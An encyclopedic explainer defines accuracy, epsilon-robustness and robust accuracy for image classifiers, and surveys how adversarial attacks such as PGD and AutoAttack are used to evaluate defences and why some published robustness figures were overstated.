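# Accuracy and Epsilon-Robustness: Measuring Whether a Classifier's Answers Survive Small Changes

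## What do accuracy and epsilon-robustness measure?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Accuracy and epsilon-robustness are both measured on a test set, a collection of labeled examples not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Epsilon-robustness is the share of test inputs for which no change of size epsilon or smaller alters the classifier's label.

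Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that look identical to a person but that a neural network labels differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) credits this result with popularising research on robustness. Researchers call the altered image in such a pair an adversarial example. A network can correctly label nearly every photograph in its test set and still have an adversarial example close to each one. Accuracy doesn't measure this, so robustness needs its own definition, which depends on what counts as a small change.

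### Norms and balls

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. A norm turns the 3,072 differences between two images into a single number that measures their size. The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest absolute difference. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The epsilon-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm.

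Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. This is why the radius that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists as typical for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm is written as 8/255, or about 0.031. It lets all 3,072 colour values change at once, each moving up or down by as much as 8 brightness levels. Some papers don't rescale. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gives its radius as 20 on the 0–255 scale, which is two and a half times as large as 8/255 once both are on the same scale, although the number 20 is hundreds of times larger than 0.031.

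An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes to all colour values, rather than each change separately. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in most of its experiments. This allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value if the rest of the picture is untouched, or of about two thirds of a level in all 3,072. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, where every value has moved by the full 8 levels, are about twelve times as far from the original picture in ℓ2 distance. A robustness score therefore means very little without its norm and radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the score also depends on where the data lie, because the same classifier can be stable around one collection of inputs and unstable around another.

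### Three scores

Take a test set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to x. For a neural network this is usually the class with the highest output. Let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. The scores are:

- Accuracy: A = (1/n) Σ 1{ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }
- Epsilon-robustness score: R = (1/n) Σ 1{ f(x′) = f(xᵢ) for every x′ in the ε-ball around xᵢ }
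- Robust accuracy: RA = (1/n) Σ 1{ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in the ε-ball around xᵢ }

The condition inside R is local constancy. Because each input belongs to its own ball, the condition inside RA holds exactly when the classifier labels xᵢ correctly and is locally constant there.

The true label yᵢ appears in A and RA but not in R. A classifier that calls a truck a frog throughout the ball therefore gets full credit for that input under R. One could even compute R on unlabelled photographs.

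The papers that define the score deliberately separate robustness from accuracy. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define the robustness radius of f at x as the shortest distance from x to any input with a different label. Robustness is then the fraction of inputs whose radius is at least r. (*From Approximation to Emergence* requires a radius strictly greater than ε. The two conventions differ only for inputs whose radius exactly equals the threshold.) In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) make independence from accuracy a postulate, and require that a classifier that gives every input the same label count as maximally robust. They also require the definition to be independent of how robustness is measured, so they treat the success rate of a particular attack,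 meaning a procedure that searches the ball for an adversarial example, as only an estimate of robustness.

R is strict because it requires every point of the ball to keep the label of the centre. Tibo and colleagues' framework also contains a milder measure, the probability that a random point of the ball keeps that label. If a classifier keeps its label on 99% of the ball around some input, that input scores 0.99 on the milder measure and 0 on R. Someone worried about sensor noise may well prefer the milder measure, but R is necessary when an opponent can pick the worst point available.

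A small example shows how the scores fit together. Ten test inputs fall into four groups:

| | Same label over the whole ball | Label changes somewhere in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong label | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the ten are correct, so A = 90%. Three are locally constant, so R = 30%. Two are both correct and locally constant, so RA = 20%.

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" to every input, on a test set with ten equally common classes. It is right only about the cats, so A = 10%. Its label never changes, so R = 100% at any radius and in any norm. Its correct answers on the cats don't change either, so RA = 10%. This example is the standard warning against reading R alone, because a classifier can get a perfect epsilon-robustness score while ignoring its input.

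### What one score implies about another

RA counts the inputs that are both correct and locally constant, so it can't exceed A or R. There is a floor too. Adding A and R counts the inputs that have both properties twice. Subtracting RA removes the double count and leaves the share of inputs with at least one of the properties, which is at most 1. So A + R − RA ≤ 1, and since no share is negative,

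max(0, A + R − 1) ≤ RA ≤ min(A, R).

For the ten inputs above, this gives a range from 20% to 30%. The actual value is 20%, the bottom of the range, because the one wrong answer is stable. If that answer were unstable and one of the seven unstable correct answers were stable instead, A and R would not change, but RA would be 30%. For the always-"cat" classifier, both ends of the range are 10%.

Tibo and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for random changes, which they call "trivial but noteworthy". Suppose a classifier has accuracy α, a random change to the input changes its predicted label with probability δ, and the same change alters the true label with probability at most some small γ. Then accuracy on the changed inputs is at least α − δ − γ. When γ = 0, substituting A for α and R for 1 − δ gives the earlier bound, A + R − 1.

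If robust accuracy is zero, R is at most 1 − A, because setting RA = 0 in the floor gives A + R − 1 ≤ 0. The RobustBench leaderboard, a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so that network's epsilon-robustness score is at most 5.22%. The score can be above zero because the network may give the same wrong label throughout the ball around some of the 5.22% of test images it mislabels.

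Published evaluations rarely settle how many. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the usual practice: run the attack on the correctly classified images, since an adversarial example of an image that the model already gets wrong means little. That is sensible if RA is the target, but it leaves the bottom row of the table unexplored. What one can always say is

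RA ≤ R ≤ RA + (1 − A),

because R exceeds RA by exactly the share of inputs that are wrong and locally constant, and no more than 1 − A of the inputs are wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy the two scores differ by at most five points. For one with 60% accuracy they could differ by forty, and quoting one as if it were the other would be a serious mistake. There is a further catch. An attack can miss an adversarial example, so a robust accuracy that comes from an attack is an upper bound on the true one. With such a figure only the right-hand half of the bracket still holds.

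### Splitting the robust error

Robust error, 1 − RA, lumps together two failures, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, pull them apart. An input counts against RA either because the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or because the classifier gets it right and then changes its answer somewhere in the ball. No input does both, so the shares add:

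1 − RA = (1 − A) + (A − RA).

Zhang and colleagues call the terms robust error, natural error and boundary error. A correctly classified input counts toward boundary error when it lies within ε of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label switches. For the ten inputs, the split is 80% = 10% + 70%. For the always-"cat" classifier, it is 90% = 90% + 0%. Although the totals are similar, more stability would help the first classifier a great deal but not the second, which has no boundary error to reduce.

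Boundary error counts only the correct answers that flip inside the ball, whereas 1 − R also counts the wrong answers that flip.

The same paper uses this split to design a training method, TRADES. The TRADES objective has one term that compares the network's output with the true label and another that penalises changes in the output within the ball, without using the true label. People therefore train directly for the label-free condition behind R, with a weight that sets how much it counts against accuracy.

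Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with a toy problem. Inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has A = 100%, but every input lies within ε of the edge of its stripe, so R = 0% and RA = 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has A = 50%, R = 100% and RA = 50%, so its robust accuracy is higher than the perfect classifier's. Whether real data resemble the stripes is an empirical question, but the example is a very useful test of the definitions. The correct label changes inside the ball around each input, and robust accuracy penalizes a perfect classifier for changing its answer to match.

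### Same words, different scores

Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by one question: when the classifier labels the altered input x′, what should one compare that label with? The candidates are the classifier's own label at x, the true label at x, and the true label at x′. Their names for the resulting errors are prediction change, corrupted instance and error region. Applying all of them to the stripes gives:

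| Compare the label at x′ with | Name of the error | Error of the perfect classifier | Error of the always-"positive" classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| the classifier's label at x | prediction change (1 − R) | 100% | 0% |
| the true label at x | corrupted instance (1 − RA) | 100% | 50% |
| the true label at x′ | error region | 0% | 100% |

The choice of definition reverses the ranking. Diochnos and colleagues say the definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original inputs and the true label does not change within the ball. The second condition is plausible for photographs and changes too small to see. Diochnos and colleagues still argue for the error-region definition because, they say, it is the only one that guarantees in every setting that the classifier has made a real mistake.

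Learning theorists have their own names for this, and one of them is misleading. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) contrasts "exact in the ball" risk with "constant in the ball" risk. The latter corresponds to 1 − RA and not to 1 − R, because evaluating it requires the correct label of x, although its name suggests local constancy. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) identifies exact-in-the-ball risk with the error-region notion and constant-in-the-ball risk with the corrupted-input one. Both papers work with the exact version. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a reason by considering a ball that covers the whole input space. A constant function then has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, whereas the true labelling still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk. The practical argument for the constant-in-the-ball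 version is that nobody has true labels for all the points in a ball, while RA needs only the labels at the centres, which a test set provides.

Outside learning theory, the main disagreement in terminology is over the word "robust". Wang and colleagues use "robustness" for R and "astuteness" for RA. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses the same terms and notes that astuteness at radius 0 is plain accuracy. R at radius 0 is 100% for every classifier, however inaccurate. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also use both terms in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, but let the region around each input differ in size. Yang and colleagues treat "robust accuracy" and "astuteness" as synonyms.

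Other papers include the correct label in the definition of "robust". *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) defines robustness for an input together with its label, and counts any nearby input with a label other than the true one as an adversarial example, so a misclassified input can never be robust. Of the ten inputs in the earlier table, three are robust by Wang and colleagues' definition and two by this one. The quickest way to tell which kind of definition a paper uses is to check whether the true label, usually written y, appears in it.

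Some papers report the complement of robustness, 1 − R. Bastani and colleagues call this "adversarial frequency", the probability that an input has a differently labelled neighbour within ε, and estimate it by the share of test inputs that have one. They pair it with "adversarial severity", the average distance to the nearest such neighbour among the inputs that have one. A smaller distance is worse. Papers on proofs also report "verified robust accuracy", which is a lower bound on RA. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) defines it as the percentage of test points that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof of local constancy.

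The letter ε also means different things in different papers. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) write r for the radius of the ball and use ε for the fraction of its volume that may be misclassified. Their network is "ε-robust" at an input if more than 1 − ε of the ball gets the correct label. With ε = 0.01, a network that errs on half a percent of the ball passes. The same network fails under local constancy, which a single misclassified point violates. Huang and colleagues defend the looser condition on the grounds that regions with no adversarial examples are often tiny and that many safety standards specify a low failure rate rather than zero. But their ε is a fraction of volume and the ε in "epsilon-ball" is a radius, and there is no conversion between them.

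### A share of test inputs, or a claim about all inputs

R is a share of the inputs in a test set. Like accuracy, it ideally also estimates the share among future inputs from the same source. If the test set is a random sample of 10,000 inputs and we know whether local constancy holds for each one, the standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point. But it is hard to determine whether local constancy holds. Wang and colleagues observe that astuteness, unlike accuracy, can't be measured on a test set without some way to certify a lower bound on the robustness radius.

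Even a good estimate of a share of inputs does not guarantee the result for the next input. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) make the same criticism of methods that check one given input at a time, because the result for that input does not carry over to unseen ones.

Only a constant classifier can be locally constant everywhere. If a classifier labels one input "cat" and another "truck", the label must switch somewhere on the straight line between them, and any point within ε of the switch has both labels in its ball. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for counting over the data distribution, since the aim is to keep the switches away from inputs that actually occur. A classifier can therefore have R = 100% on a test set and still have unstable points elsewhere.

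Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, define a useful robustness property for all inputs by letting the classifier decline to answer. Their classifier has an additional label, ⊥, for "no reliable answer". It is globally robust if any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) instead uses "global" for adversarial frequency, which is an average over inputs and does not guarantee robustness at any particular input.

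A classifier that always declines to answer, returning ⊥, is globally robust in Leino and colleagues' sense, so global robustness, like R, needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) objects that global robustness can't verify existing classifiers, because they can't return ⊥, but it also shows how to convert them. The converted classifier keeps the original label wherever that label is provably stable and returns ⊥ elsewhere. Proving that the label is constant out to radius ε/2 is enough. If two inputs within ε of each other both have such proofs, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so their labels must agree. The converted classifier answers only where it has a proof, so the share of test inputs it answers can't exceed the original classifier's R at radius ε/2.

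## What can a search for adversarial examples show?

Local constancy is a claim about every input in a ball, so a single input with a different label refutes it. If someone finds an altered photograph of a truck that is within ε of the original and that the network labels "frog", anyone can confirm the refutation by running the network once. A search that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove local constancy, because there may be one where the search didn't look. Checking every possible image is infeasible. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which allows up to 17^3072 images, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

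This is why a robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. The leaderboard therefore reports the upper bound. How tight it is depends entirely on the attack, except that a bound of 0% must be exact.

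### Following the gradient

Most attacks use calculus to guide the search. For each image, a network produces one number zᵢ per class, and the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) converts these numbers into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where y is the true label. It is close to zero when the network gives the true label nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of L with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, lists for each colour value how fast the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly.

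The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses this gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every colour value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no other change in the ℓ∞ ball would raise it more. The increase would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which can be large because thousands of small contributions add up.

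The loss curves, though, so one big step can overshoot. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) attacked an ordinarily trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The network labelled 98.7% of unaltered digits correctly, 76.5% after a single-step attack, and none after an attack with five shorter steps. The single-step result therefore overstated the network's robust accuracy by 76.5 percentage points.

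That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the ℓ∞ norm its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips any colour value that differs from its original level by more than ε, setting it to the nearest allowed value. The attack also keeps all values between 0 and 1. The search usually starts at a random point in the ball. Because different starting points can lead to different end points, a careful evaluator restarts the attack several times and counts the input as broken if any run succeeds.

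Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describes a typical set-up with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. The steps add up to 5ε, enough to cross a ball that is 2ε wide. A small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, had an accuracy of 91.61%, but under this attack it labelled none of the 10,000 test images correctly at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2.

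PGD can also fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures partly to the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations, often well short of the maximum, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50 steps of the same size.

The cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. Suppose a network's highest output leads all the others by 20, and we multiply every output by ten. No label changes, so A, R and RA stay the same. But the lead is now 200, so the other classes' probabilities are about e^−200, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein saw this with the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 paper. PGD made the network look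 far more robust than it was until they divided its outputs by a constant.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new network. It runs the attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, so that it can explore the whole ball, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One run maximises the cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

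DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest outputs. The numerator measures how far the true class leads its nearest rival. Multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the DLR doesn't change and the trick with rescaled outputs no longer works. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. For the network from *Sensible adversarial learning*, aiming at each class separately lowered the DLR attack's figure from 48.41% to 35.93%.

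Changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy more than changing the step rule did. Across 43 networks, the average was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

Of the other two attacks, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that makes the network predict another class, rather than the highest loss within a fixed ball, and succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It is a black-box attack, meaning it uses only the network's outputs, whereas a white-box attack such as PGD also uses the network's internals to compute gradients.

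Croce and Hein's results show why all four attacks are worth running. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly under each attack, at a radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
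| A 2020 network by Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Tested with cross-entropy alone, the network by Pang and colleagues would have appeared to have almost 90% robust accuracy, when it has none. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-Winners-Take-All. Square Attack did best there but was by far the weakest on the Jacobian network. Two attacks that break a similar share of images may break different ones, so the last column can be lower than any single attack's result.

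Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

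### Searching for R instead of RA

All these attacks estimate RA. An attack that estimates R must try to change the network's own label f(x), so f(x) must replace the true label y in both the loss and the success check. When the network classifies x correctly, the two labels are the same, so the usual run works for both scores. The search for R must also cover misclassified inputs, which the usual protocol skips.

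The simplest way to search for violations of R with existing software is to run the attack on all test images, using the network's predictions in place of the true labels. The share of images that survive is then an upper bound on R. With the true labels, the attack would not test misclassified images properly. If the network classifies a truck as a frog, the usual check would report success immediately, because the predicted label is not "truck". Even without that check, the usual loss steers the attack toward lowering the probability of "truck", which it can do by raising the probability of "frog". A search for R has to lower the probability of "frog" instead. If it finds an altered image that the network classifies as "truck", local constancy has failed, even though the new answer is correct.

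Chan and colleagues define a robust model by the condition behind R, that the network gives an image the same label before and after a small change, but their result tables list accuracy on altered images, which estimates RA. Readers of papers like this one can easily mistake the reported accuracy for an estimate of R.

Durgule also trained a network by adversarial training, which uses examples that an attack has altered to raise the error. With ε = 0.2 in training, this network had an accuracy of 84.43%, and 68.24% of its answers survived PGD at the same radius. Under the usual protocol, nobody attacked the 15.57% of images that the network misclassified, so these figures show only that R is at most 83.81%. Running the modified attack on those 1,557 images could lower the bound by up to 15.57 points, and it would take less computation than the original evaluation.

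### When the gradient is misleading

A network can have adversarial examples close to almost every input and still have gradients that don't lead to them, which is called gradient masking. Rescaled outputs cause it by accident, but Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to cause it.

k-Winners-Take-All replaces the simple function that ordinarily acts on each number in a layer separately. It keeps the k largest numbers in the layer and sets the rest to zero, with k equal to a fixed fraction of the layer's size. A tiny change to the input can alter which numbers are among the k largest, and then the output jumps. A gradient describes the function only up to the next jump, so it is a poor guide to what the network does a short distance away. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested the design because researchers had previously argued that masking gradients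 is fundamentally flawed, and a defense that succeeded this way would have contradicted them.

According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Xiao and colleagues tested the defence with PGD, two other gradient-based attacks and a weak attack that transferred adversarial examples from another network. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the network on more of the test images than the gradient-based attacks run before it, by over ten percentage points. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the network, can do anything a black-box attacker without that access can do, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attacks have gone wrong. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and the robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They also added a warning to AutoAttack that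 appears whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator changes to suit the defence, and repeating a standard attack is a mild example. *Beware the Black-Box* reports that the re-test of k-Winners-Take-All went further, using PGD with 400 iterations and averaging to estimate the gradient better. Averaging plausibly helps because the effects of individual jumps partly cancel, leaving the broader slope of the loss. RobustBench lists the result as 0.16%, although for a different network with the same design that had also been adversarially trained.

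Other adaptive attacks compute gradients using a substitute for all or part of the defended network. If a defence adds a component to an existing network, the evaluator can find adversarial examples for the unmodified network and try them on the modified one, which is called a transfer attack. The evaluator can also run the added component unchanged but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each method has lowered scores listed on RobustBench. Two of the defences affected are Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block that solves a differential equation, and MeanSparse, which adds an operator that makes the network's internal features sparser. Both build on adversarially trained networks that have their own RobustBench rows.

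| Modified network | Unmodified network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE (transfer attack) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 (BPDA) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 (BPDA) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In every row, the modification seems to help under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack lowers the modified network's accuracy below that of the original network. The drops are small compared with the collapse of k-Winners-Take-All because the modified networks are still adversarially trained.

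RobustBench excludes some designs because standard attacks work poorly on them. Croce and colleagues require networks to have gradients that are not generally zero, to give the same output each time for the same input, and to do no optimisation while classifying. They say that defences outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. Croce and Hein's tests of nine randomised networks support this. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise, and seven of the nine networks scored more than 10 points below their reported figures. The restrictions make the leaderboard more reliable, but they also keep out any good defence of an excluded kind.

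### Two defences that scored near zero

Two defences near the bottom of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 avoided adversarial training because it takes so much computation. ClusTR has an accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network, or JARN, has 93.79% and 0.26%. Both began from the observation that adversarially trained networks have internal features and gradients that make more sense to people, and both were used to test whether training for that side effect would also make a network robust.

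JARN works on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient looks faintly like the image in adversarially trained networks and like noise in ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues trained a second network to tell gradients from real images, and trained the classifier to fool it. They supported the idea with a theorem from earlier work, under which a simplified measure of robustness is at most the alignment between gradient and image plus a further term. Better alignment raises this upper bound but does not guarantee greater robustness, so Chan and colleagues relied on experiments to show that robustness increased.

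Chan and colleagues used the single gradient-sign step and PGD with 5 to 40 steps as their attacks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Croce and Hein list the robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 as 15.5%. Auto-PGD alone, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, cut this to 2.06%, so most of the difference seems to come from a longer search with better step sizes. The remaining attacks cut it to 0.26%. The MNIST result is also suspect, because Chan and colleagues reported 98.1% after 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.3, whereas the best of the nine MNIST networks Croce and Hein tested at that radius kept 93.96%.

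*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) reported that its training method, ClusTR, beat adversarially trained classifiers by 3% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on SVHN under PGD attacks at 8/255. ClusTR first trains a network normally, then removes its last layer and continues training so that each image's features move towards a cluster centre for its own class and away from the centres of other classes. A new image gets the class of the nearest cluster.

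Alfarra and colleagues also proved that the label cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input. For two classes with centres μ₁ and μ₂, and an image whose features g(x) lie closer to μ₁, the distance is

(‖g(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖g(x) − μ₁‖²) / (2 · L_g · ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖)

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the features, the most they can change per unit of change in the input. ClusTR's training enlarges the numerator and does nothing to hold down L_g. If L_g is huge, as it can be in a deep network, the guaranteed distance is tiny however well the clusters separate. Alfarra and colleagues computed the guarantee only for small networks on synthetic data, and for the real datasets they relied on PGD.

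The gap between their result and 0.00% has more than one possible explanation. They tested a ResNet18, while the leaderboard row is for a larger WideResNet-28-10, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain a complete loss of robust accuracy. Their attack is a more likely cause. It maximised the cross-entropy of probabilities that ClusTR computes from exponentials of squared distances, divided by the clusters' spread. Tight, well-separated clusters push these probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the gradient of the cross-entropy disappears. This explanation remains a guess because nobody has published a test that isolates the cause. The 0.00% is not in doubt, because there is an adversarial example for every image that the leaderboard's network had labelled correctly.

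By contrast, adversarial training has held up. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

### Watching the search, and widening it

Could an evaluator spot a weak attack by watching it run? Durgule recorded each step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for each of three networks: the ordinarily trained one and two adversarially trained ones, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The records cover the loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first became wrong. Durgule left out images that the network already misclassified because they might add "trivially stable or degenerate" behaviour to the statistics, but stable wrong answers are what separates R from RA.

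Durgule concludes that loss curves don't show how robust a network is, while the number of steps to failure does. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. This comparison is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are expected. The gradients are more informative. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2, so smooth, consistent gradients are no sign of robustness. Steps to failure unsurprisingly tracks robustness best, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy on the images tested.

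Durgule also takes the loss levelling off as a sign that 20 steps were enough. Croce and Hein's experiments count against this, because the loss under fixed-step PGD often levelled off at a lower value than Auto-PGD could reach. Durgule acknowledges that the study is limited by its use of one dataset and one small network.

Another way to judge an attack is to compare it with many others. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the network wrong. For each image, such an attack returns a distance d(x) that can't be smaller than the true minimum. The share of images with d(x) > ε is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy at radius ε, and the same set of distances gives a bound for every ε. When several attacks run on the same image, d(x) is the smallest distance any of them finds.

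Scionis and colleagues tested seven such attacks on 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They used 1,000 images for each network and norm. They call the smallest distances found by all the attacks together the attack frontier. Running every attack takes a lot of computation, so they built combinations that need less. They used a greedy procedure, which repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack brings the result closest to the frontier for the number of queries used. A query is one pass forwards or backwards through the network, and they stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and checked them on the other 13.

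At AutoAttack's standard radii, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks in the ℓ2 norm, by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet network, it lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In the ℓ∞ norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. AutoAttack is therefore harder to improve on in ℓ∞, where researchers have used it most, than in ℓ2. When Scionis and colleagues compared whole curves, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks in ℓ∞, but they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten radii. They also found that the ranking of networks changes with the radius. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over the range tested.

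The frontier shows only the best that seven attacks could do. All seven follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that such attacks may fail against defences that mask gradients. The attack that mattered most against k-Winners-Take-All didn't use gradients.

They suggest testing a new network with 4,000 queries and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established network tested with 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust. Both curves are only upper bounds on the true values, and a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve below the new one's.

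### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy only on the test images, not on all the images the network might be given. If the n test images are a random sample and a share p of them survive the attack, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images and p near 50%, this is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 3 points either way.

A gap of a point or two between networks tested on 1,000 images is therefore weak evidence that one is really better. But if two attacks are run on the same network and images, and one breaks 15 more images than the other, it has found 15 more real adversarial examples, and its lower accuracy is the better bound for that test set.

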